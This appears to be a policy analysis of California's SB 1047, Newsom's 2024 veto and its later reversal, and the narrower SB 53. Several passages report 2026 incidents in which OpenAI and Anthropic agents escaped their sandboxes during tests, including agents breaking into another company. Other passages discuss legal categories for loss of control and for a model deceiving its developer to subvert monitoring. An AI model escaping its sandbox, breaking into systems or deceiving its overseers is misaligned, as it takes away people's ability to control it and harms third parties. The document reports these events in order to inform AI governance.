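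Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made this argument in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that original developers would stop releasing models openly if they were liable for what other people did with them, and that small companies that could not afford to train their own models would then lose access. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar case in an essay for *Fortune* in August 2024, adding that university researchers would suffer too.

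Gandhi replied that a company spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning would take over responsibility for the result, and that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Both points are correct, but they leave much of the objection unanswered because the final text still required the original developer to consider, before release, how people might cheaply modify the model.

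Suppose Meta had trained a covered model to refuse questions about making biological weapons and then published its parameters. Anyone could have trained the refusals away at little cost, and Meta could not have recalled the copies. If the altered model would have substantially helped an attacker, Meta would probably have had to keep the parameters private or remove the dangerous knowledge before release. If the attacker could have done almost as much without the model, Meta could have published the parameters. The bill would have restricted models that became dangerous without their safeguards but allowed most open releases.

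The two sides disagreed partly about whether such models were coming soon. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report in which a US Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. That advice concerned the models that existed then, none of which was large enough for SB 1047 to cover.

After the August rewrite, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that a developer could release a model in another state and Californians would download it. The bill made no exception for developers elsewhere, but a state court would have struggled to enforce it against a foreign company with no business in California. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred to guard against biological weapons through federal control of the materials and equipment needed to make them. Such controls would work even against someone using a foreign model, but they would not address cyberattacks.

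### Shutdowns and startups

Lofgren also feared that "kill switches" would ruin businesses built on AI models, since no entrepreneur would depend on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. The bill did not give developers the power to turn off models that others had downloaded. Developers can already turn off models that run on their own servers, so the bill would have added little to the risk for customers using those models.

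Andreessen Horowitz had found a real gap in the earlier wording. The June text limited the shutdown of "derivatives" to those a developer controlled, but it did not put the same limit on the covered model itself, which the final text did. The firm also compared kill switches to deliberate weaknesses in encryption, which hackers can exploit. That comparison assumed that developers would build the switch into the model. The Assembly committee had changed the definition in June so that developers could build the switch into the hardware that trains or runs the model, and wrote that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". A shutdown system on a company's servers would still need protection from intruders, as other critical controls do.

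The firm's letter was less reliable on startups. The firm argued that many young AI companies already spent more than $100 million on training, but it cited the total they had raised from investors, while the bill counted only the cost of computation for a single model. It warned that three existing models had already passed 3 × 10^25 operations, but they had done so in their original training, and the bill applied that figure to fine-tuning a covered model. It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law, although the June definition of a developer excluded people who made minor modifications.

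Its complaint that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost was sound, and the August amendment added a fixed one. That change also partly addressed another complaint, that the Frontier Model Division would have had too much discretion over the thresholds.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* identified a weakness that no amendment fixed. Because computing prices fall quickly, one company might train a model just above the cost threshold and take on years of duties, while a competitor could train an equally capable model for less six months later and have none. The coalition considered this nonsensical. Developers needed a fixed date for measuring the cost to know whether the bill covered their models, but this meant that two equally dangerous models could face different rules.

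### Whether the science was ready

Lofgren called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and objected that the bill made developers follow federal guidance that did not exist. The March version did require them to implement all relevant guidance. By the time she wrote, on 7 August, they only had to consider it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published draft guidance in July. Her broader point still applied to the amended bill, because developers would have had to judge whether their models could cause a disaster, and there was no agreed test for that.

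Gandhi answered that leading companies had already promised the White House they would test their models for such risks, so they evidently thought such testing was possible. Anthropic (2024) argued in its letter to Newsom that, since nobody yet knew the best precautions, the law should require companies to have a safety plan and hold them responsible for its quality, without prescribing its contents. The final bill largely took that approach.

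Lofgren also thought the bill neglected discrimination, disinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. Gandhi agreed that it did not address these harms and said they needed separate laws. The trade group Chamber of Progress said the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent had "no basis in reality". The Senate committee, by contrast, cited a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

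Another R Street Institute letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), accepted that the sponsors had amended the bill in good faith but said the amendments could not fix its fundamental problem, which was that it regulated how companies developed models. Andreessen Horowitz argued similarly that building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network was already a crime. However, criminal law mostly deals with attackers, and often only after an attack. The bill's supporters wanted precautions beforehand from the companies best placed to prevent an attack, and the final text kept that purpose.

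### How the sides lined up

Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then called it "ill informed" and cited both the eight members and Li, according to Lovely. OpenAI's letter cited Pelosi and Lofgren. Much of the opposition thus rested on the same few arguments. The August amendments did not win the eight members over. Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the public reporting requirements, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute but still wanted the Legislature to reject the bill.

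Google and Microsoft also sent critical letters. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) noted that they and Meta had said little about the whistleblower protections.

The bill's most prominent supporters among researchers were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks. Hinton told the Senate committee that nobody, himself included, had predicted how far AI would progress, and that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". Bengio argued that models above a certain level of capability could threaten public safety and so needed proper testing. Their support made it hard to present the bill as the work of people who did not understand the technology, though it did not establish how likely a catastrophe was.

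Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, wrote in late August that California "should probably pass" the bill, in a post that iSideWith reproduced. He likened it to regulating any other product that might endanger the public. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign. Some OpenAI employees had warned in a June letter, which the Assembly committee quoted, that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter supported the case for protecting whistleblowers but did not mention SB 1047.

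Anthropic stood between the two camps. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its main objection was that a new state office would write detailed rules and punish companies before any harm occurred. It described the August text as roughly halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was "not certain of this". It expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years, and it valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, since nothing then stopped them from misleading the public.

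Anthropic still worried about several features of the final text. GovOps could have used its rules for auditors to impose detailed requirements indirectly, and the Attorney General could still have sought injunctions before any harm occurred. The company also disliked the requirement that cloud providers check their customers, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. It thought these burdens would be manageable if officials showed restraint. It also blamed the bill's supporters for attracting unnecessary opposition by paying too little attention, until very late, to the burdens the bill might impose.

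### What the polls measured

Both sides claimed public support. Gandhi told the House Democrats that 77 percent of likely California voters backed SB 1047, but did not say who had paid for the poll or what the question was. The figure came from a David Binder Research survey for the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. The question was about a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks, which few people would oppose in the abstract.

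The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll with a very different result, 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Its question described a bill that would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI, and would make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". It also included the statement that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The final bill had no such agency, and its cost thresholds would have exempted almost all small startups.

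The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support in its polls rose from 59 percent in early July to 70 percent in late August. Its description of the bill was the most accurate of the three, but it left out the costs and the opponents' arguments. The polls show that Californians liked the idea of safety testing, but many turned against the bill when a pollster presented it as a threat to jobs and small companies.

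## Why Newsom vetoed the bill, and how his reasons have held up

Newsom returned SB 1047 to the Senate with a three-page letter. He agreed with the bill's supporters that AI might cause a catastrophe and that California should act before one happened. He objected that the bill regulated the wrong models and was written before there was enough evidence. He did not mention the audits, the incident reports, the whistleblower protections or the shutdown duty, known as the "kill switch", so he had no stated objection to retract when he revived the kill switch two years later.

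### The veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) began with the AI industry's importance to California, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then raised what he saw as the main question, whether a law should apply to a model because of its cost and computation or because of its actual risks.

Newsom gave two reasons for rejecting size as the test for which models to regulate. Smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". Such a law might also hold back innovation that served the public. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system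 performed them. Finally, he wanted rules to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their abilities are developing, and to keep pace with the technology.

He conceded a lot. He wrote that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He disagreed with those who thought there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in regulating national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

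Some who welcomed the veto did not share that view. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto and agreed that rules should rest on empirical data, but repeated that the federal government should make them.

Newsom misdescribed the bill's Board of Frontier Models. He wrote that it would "oversee the development of these models", and Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) described it similarly. The board would have supervised GovOps's rules and guidance, with no say over how a company developed a particular model.

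### Size and cost as the test

The best case for Newsom's first objection is that a law based on model size can err in both directions. It may burden a very large model that turns out to be harmless and miss a small one that can help someone make a weapon. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener mocked the letter for claiming that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", but a law can have both faults at once.

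The bill, however, used size to decide which developers had to investigate their models, not as proof of danger. Each of those developers had to assess what its model could do, and the safeguards it needed depended on the results. Heim and Koessler (2024) defended this use of computation in *Training Compute Thresholds*, arguing that regulators should use it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not to determine which precautions a developer must take. A developer whose large model proved harmless would still have had to pay for tests, security and a yearly audit. Newsom did not estimate that cost, but it would have been modest for a company that had just spent more than $100 million on computation.

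His point about smaller models was stronger, and the bill's critics had helped create the problem. After they complained, Wiener had dropped the performance test, which could have covered the kind of efficient model Newsom warned about.

One such model appeared three months after the veto. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as the leading American chatbots of the time on many standard tests. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model used 37 billion parameters for each token and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

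6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3's training used about a thirtieth of the computation the bill set as its threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run, excluding earlier research and experiments, at $5.6 million, about an eighteenth of the bill's $100 million minimum. Even if GovOps had later lowered the computation threshold, the cost minimum would still have excluded the model.

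DeepSeek's result fitted a longer trend. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer in September 2026 could match a 10^26-operation model from the time of the veto with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The estimate is rough, since their range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, implies that the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of 3 to 28 over those two years.

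Newsom's warning about specialized models has some support from biology. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) describes a model that learns from DNA sequences instead of text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which works out at roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. King and colleagues (2025) then used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses cannot infect people, and the work took skilled biologists. Still, the research shows that a model trained with about a fiftieth of the computing power in the bill's threshold can do something directly relevant to biological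 weapons, and SB 1047 would have put no duties on its developers.

None of this favors a veto over a broader bill. Without SB 1047, both the large models and the small ones were free of its duties. Lawmakers also had examples of how to cover small models without covering everyone:

- President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 was well above the lower figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
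- The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, for example because of their abilities or their number of users.
- Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that duties should depend on the developer, for instance on how much it spends each year on AI research and development. This would cover a company's smaller models and its unreleased ones, though it could miss a small laboratory with a dangerous specialized model.

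The first two were already in place when Newsom wrote his letter. He could have cited either as the kind of amendment he wanted, but he named no alternative. But the experts who advised him in 2026 proposed a way to cover some models below the threshold.

### Where and how people use a model

Newsom's second objection reflects the common practice of regulating a technology by how it is used. The same model can write birthday cards or help decide which patients a hospital treats first, and only the second use seems to call for strict rules. A law about medical decisions would also apply to a small model that made them badly. Newsom signed bills of this kind in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. SB 1120 requires health insurers to consider the individual patient's medical history when they use AI to decide whether care is necessary, and AB 3030 requires health providers to tell patients when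 AI has written a message about their care.

These laws work because an insurer or a clinic knows what it is using the model for, and the state can hold it responsible. Neither condition holds for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon will not report what they are using it for. The company that trained the model is the only business in a position to find out beforehand whether it can give that help. The company has to test the whole model, because the same model that writes birthday cards can also answer questions about virology.

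This also weakens the complaint about "basic functions". SB 1047 set no rules for particular functions. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill, while the model's developer would have had the same duties no matter how many simple tasks customers used it for. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz disputed that the standards were stringent, writing that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it fairly describes much of the rest.

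The incidents of 2026 were a harder test of Newsom's view. The escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that Kuang reported began during the developers' own tests, before any hospital, bank or government office was using those agents for a critical decision. A law that applied only when a customer used a model for a sensitive purpose would not have covered them. SB 1047 would have applied to developers from before training, although they could have used a model for reasonable evaluation without the assessment the bill required before other uses.

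A defender of Newsom could answer that a test of hacking skills, run by agents that might reach the internet, is itself a high-risk environment, so a use-based law could cover it. But that law would then have to regulate what developers do with their most capable models before release. Legislators would have to decide which developers and models it covered, the same question Newsom had raised about SB 1047's threshold.

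### Evidence before rules

Newsom's third reason had the most support among researchers who were not simply hostile to regulation. If lawmakers write detailed rules before there is an agreed test for dangerous models, companies may take the wrong precautions, and the rules can be hard to remove later. Newsom listed work he thought would supply better evidence. The US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was writing guidance on national security risks, and California agencies were studying threats to critical infrastructure.

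Newsom added to that work on the day of the veto. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024) described a study of frontier models by a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Cal OES was already examining risks to energy supplies with frontier model companies, and Newsom told it to do the same for water systems the following year and for communications soon after.

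Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in evidence "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their help rebuts the charge that the bill was uninformed, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and eminent researchers disagreed among themselves. Wiener made a better complaint about timing when he said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. If Newsom's staff had raised them in the spring, he could at least have tried to address them.

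The bill would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, through developers' test records, incident reports and yearly audits. It let developers choose their tests, so much of what it required could have changed as the science did. Newsom's requirement that rules be "informed by" a study of where AI was heading was a stronger argument against the bill's fixed dollar threshold than against these duties.

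This objection is in tension with Newsom's promise not to wait for a catastrophe. Lawmakers who want to prevent the first disaster have to act on weaker evidence than a disaster would provide, such as laboratory tests and near misses. Nathan Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because threats from AI might appear quickly. The delay lasted a year, until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no catastrophe of the kind the bill defined happened in that time. SB 53 was already in force when the agents escaped in the summer of 2026, so the more relevant comparison for that incident is between what the two texts required.

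The federal work Newsom relied on also proved less secure than he had implied. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused its mission more on American competitiveness. The center continued to test models for national security risks, but it could not make companies follow its advice. By September 2026, Kuang wrote, Trump was committed to speeding up AI development and had dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

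### The threshold in the law he signed

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped its cost test, so it still covers a developer that reaches the threshold cheaply. That fixes one defect in SB 1047. But SB 53 puts its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is another test of size. Its requirements don't depend on whether a model is used in a hospital or handles sensitive data. DeepSeek-V3 and Evo 2 would both fall below its computing threshold.

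A defender could say that Newsom never ruled out computation as a test, and that he objected to attaching such heavy duties to so crude a measure. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information. If its threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some staff time, whereas under SB 1047 it would also have faced a shutdown requirement and yearly outside audits. The defender could therefore argue that a crude threshold is acceptable in a law with lighter duties. By the time he signed SB 53, the expert group he had convened had also reported, so Newsom could say that this time he had studied the evidence first.

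That accounts for his concern about innovation but not for his concern about false security. A law that leaves out small, specialized models creates at least as much false security when it requires less of the large ones. If Newsom still believed in 2025 that a threshold of 10^26 operations would mislead the public in this way, he should have had the same objection to SB 53. Either he had changed his mind about the threshold or it had never been the decisive problem. How much each bill required of developers explains his two decisions better than which models it covered, even though most of his veto letter was about coverage.

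### Whether he opposed binding rules

Newsom did accept some binding rules for AI companies. In the 30 days before the veto, he signed 17 bills on generative AI, several of which created legal duties. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. SB 942 requires the makers of certain systems to offer tools for detecting AI-generated content. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label some deceptive election material, and allowed courts to order them to comply.

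Almost all of these bills dealt with harms that were already visible, such as deepfakes. SB 896 came closest to SB 1047's subject, since it covers threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. It requires Cal OES to analyze those threats but places no safety duty on the companies whose models might cause them. Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* accused him of advertising the minor bills to cover for rejecting the important ones. The count of 17 is indeed weak evidence of action on catastrophic risk, because on that subject Newsom had so far regulated only his own agencies. Wiener was right that developers of extremely powerful AI faced no binding American restrictions, if he meant restrictions aimed at preventing catastrophe.

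Except for spending items, a California governor cannot veto part of a bill and sign the rest, which makes the reasons for a veto harder to infer. Newsom might have liked most of SB 1047 and still vetoed it because of its threshold. A governor in that position would usually say what a better bill should contain, but Newsom offered only general principles in his veto letter. It included no list of high-risk uses and no alternative test for dangerous models, so Wiener could not have used it to draft a bill that Newsom was sure to sign.

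Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, judged the veto most harshly. He told KQED that legislators had already "watered down" the bill and that its value was mainly symbolic. Newsom had a similar fear, that people would expect more of the law than it could deliver. But Marcus thought the symbol mattered, and that the veto showed Silicon Valley it could cause chaos without having to repair the damage. He was too pessimistic, at least about whether Newsom would sign any such law, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year later.

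### Other explanations for the veto

Several critics thought Newsom had reasons he left out of his veto letter. The most common charge was that he gave in to the technology industry. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, said its failure showed the "enduring power and influence" of wealthy technology companies. Consumer Watchdog said he had listened to "the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". Both inferred this from the veto and cited no meeting, message or donation that changed his decision.

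Companies tried to influence Newsom. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported for *Fortune* that the industry had lobbied intensely. But KQED found that people in the industry had lobbied heavily on both sides, as had members of Congress and Hollywood figures. The actor Mark Hamill and the director J.J. Abrams signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The companies disagreed about the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

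The letter gives mixed evidence on whether lobbying swayed Newsom. He repeated the opponents' warnings about innovation and immature science, but rejected OpenAI's main argument, that states should leave these risks to the federal government. In a press report that the blog meetrajeshwar (2024) reposted as *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, his spokesman, Bob Salladay, said the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and that the state could protect the public and encourage innovation at once. Lobbyists quite possibly brought Newsom arguments that he found convincing, which would be an ordinary kind of influence. The public record does not show whether he would have signed the bill without the lobbying.

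The state's economy is a better-supported explanation because Newsom gave it himself. He opened his letter with the 32 companies, and less than two weeks before the veto he had said at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, that the bill might have a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto in a statement, saying the bill would have put the state's place as the global center of innovation at "tremendous risk". Neither the Chamber's statement nor Newsom's letter included an estimate of how many companies would leave or how much investment the state would lose.

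Others cited Newsom's presidential ambitions. *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, an American Spectator opinion piece about a different AI bill he vetoed in 2025, also mentioned SB 1047 and said he was not going to crush the technology industry "as he eyes a presidential bid". It offered no evidence about his thinking. In 2026 reporters used the same ambition to explain the opposite behavior. When Newsom signed his September order, *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) called him a presumptive presidential candidate and noted that two possible rivals had spoken out on AI that week. Former Vice President Kamala Harris wanted to slow down advanced AI development, and Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker was promoting his state's safety law.

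Newsom's political ambition could explain both the veto and its reversal, so it does not explain much by itself. It explains more when combined with a change in public opinion, because a candidate might reasonably have seen regulating AI as the greater political risk in 2024 and ignoring it as the greater risk in 2026. This is plausible, but it is still a guess about his motives.

### How Newsom explained his change of position

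In September 2026, Newsom publicly presented the order as the next step in a steady policy. In *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), he accused Trump of ignoring his responsibility to protect Americans and said of California, "We're not waiting around." His statement there did not mention SB 1047. The announcement of the order itself, which Curi quoted, described Trump and Congress as "asleep at the wheel". *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, Fox Business, 2026) reported that he also called for stricter federal regulation.

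This fits what Newsom wrote in 2024, that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress had not acted then either. But the administration had changed. In 2024 Newsom could point to a federal institute that was preparing guidance under a president who supported the work. Two years later the president wanted AI development to go faster.

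Kuang put more weight on public alarm. Besides the agents' escapes, she pointed to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September while warning that AI could "kill all humans". The timing supports her account, since Newsom issued the order within weeks of the publicity. He also addressed the incidents directly in the order by asking how companies should report a wider range of loss-of-control events.

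By September 2026 Newsom could also take up the idea of a kill switch without the fight he would have had with most of the industry two years earlier. In 2024 OpenAI had warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation. By the time of the order, several industry leaders had endorsed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown in AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the two oversight bills Newsom signed that month, and Curi noted that Newsom's position on a kill switch matched what leading developers were already working toward.

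That makes it hard to infer from the reversal why Newsom vetoed the bill. He would have acted much as he did whether he had always supported a shutdown requirement and disliked only the rest of the bill, or had been waiting for the companies to stop objecting. A clearer test would be whether he supported a binding rule that the largest developers opposed. In late November 2026, Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) quoted him as "ready to go" on new AI safety laws if legislative leaders agreed, but he had less than six weeks left in office to sign one.

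## SB 53, the narrower law signed in 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a study of frontier models that became the basis for SB 53. Three academics led it: Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions in June 2025. Wiener, who had introduced SB 53 that January, rewrote it to put some of those conclusions into law.

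### What the experts recommended

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 went beyond the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that evidence about the most serious risks was incomplete, but they did not think lawmakers had to wait for a disaster. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, and noted that much more had accumulated since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

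Their main proposal was to "trust but verify". AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should draw on their knowledge but have ways to check what they say. The group cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about the dangers of smoking, as a warning. AI developers were already secretive on some subjects. In a 2024 index, the major ones averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release.

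Bommasani and colleagues called outside assessment essential because a company can disclose only what it knows and has commercial reasons to judge its own product favorably. They also favored legal protection for independent safety researchers, since companies' terms of service often forbid their work. SB 53 does not include this protection.

They suggested requiring developers to report incidents and letting users do so voluntarily. They recommended starting with a short list of tightly defined harms, because a broad list could make important reports harder to find. They also wanted officials to review the list regularly, and suggested giving agencies the power to widen it. They warned that companies might not comply, since mandatory reporting systems in other fields, such as vaccine safety, seem to miss many cases.

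The group compared ways to set the threshold for which developers to cover, based on a developer's size, the cost of training, a model's measured abilities or its impact on the public. A developer can measure a model's abilities and impact only after training, so neither works as a threshold for precautions required earlier. The group advised lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of each rule, and to make sure they could later change both the measure and the cutoff.

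### How legislators narrowed the bill

SB 53 was already much milder than SB 1047 when legislators began to cut it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that, by its hearing on 11 September 2025, they had removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, written for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

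Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified approval, supported SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and would keep them from doing less because of competition. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. These three groups wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation, and objected that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine. The final law gives no grace period, but the size of a fine depends on the severity of the violation.

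When Newsom signed the law, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar rules.

### Which developers it covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes the developer's own later fine-tuning, so a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 to refine the model would exceed the threshold. A startup that adapts another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

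SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and suits a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on DNA might not be covered, however large it is. Newsom warned about small, specialized models in his veto message, but SB 53 may also exclude large specialized ones.

The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliated companies, in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would not qualify. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against such general thresholds because small companies can build influential and risky models, and the trade groups quoted that passage to legislators. As the table shows, SB 53 also addresses smaller developers, contrary to what the trade groups suggested.

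| Rule | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Transparency report for each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months, to Cal OES |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and about following the framework |
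| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Fines under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

By 1 January 2027, and each year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, which only the Legislature can change.

### What developers must disclose

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

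- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047 defined critical harm more broadly. Its damage threshold was half that of SB 53, and it could also have covered an attack in which criminals followed a model's precise instructions to shut down a power grid themselves. That attack would probably fit none of SB 53's categories.

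The developer must describe in the framework its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects, but a company breaks the law if it fails to keep a commitment it has published.

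The company can also change the commitment without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies have made such changes to their voluntary policies. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels.

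Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card, which companies already publish with most major models, can serve as the report.

A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

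### Critical safety incidents

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their modification or removal, if someone dies or is physically injured as a result;
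- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- death or bodily injury caused by the loss of control of a frontier model;
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only SB 53's rule on deception covers near misses. If a thief copied a model's parameters, the developer would have to report it only if someone was hurt as a result, whereas SB 1047 could have required a report of the theft itself within 72 hours. If an agent escaped and did $900 million in damage without injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report that either, unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

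Legislators limited some of these categories to actual harm shortly before the final votes, but did so inconsistently. The theft of a model's parameters that leads only to property damage still counts as a critical safety incident under the law's whistleblower provisions, but not under its reporting rule.

The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July 2026, when its agents broke into another company, but that evaluation tested hacking skill. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to interpret, and the developer judges first whether an event meets it.

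### Whistleblowers and fines

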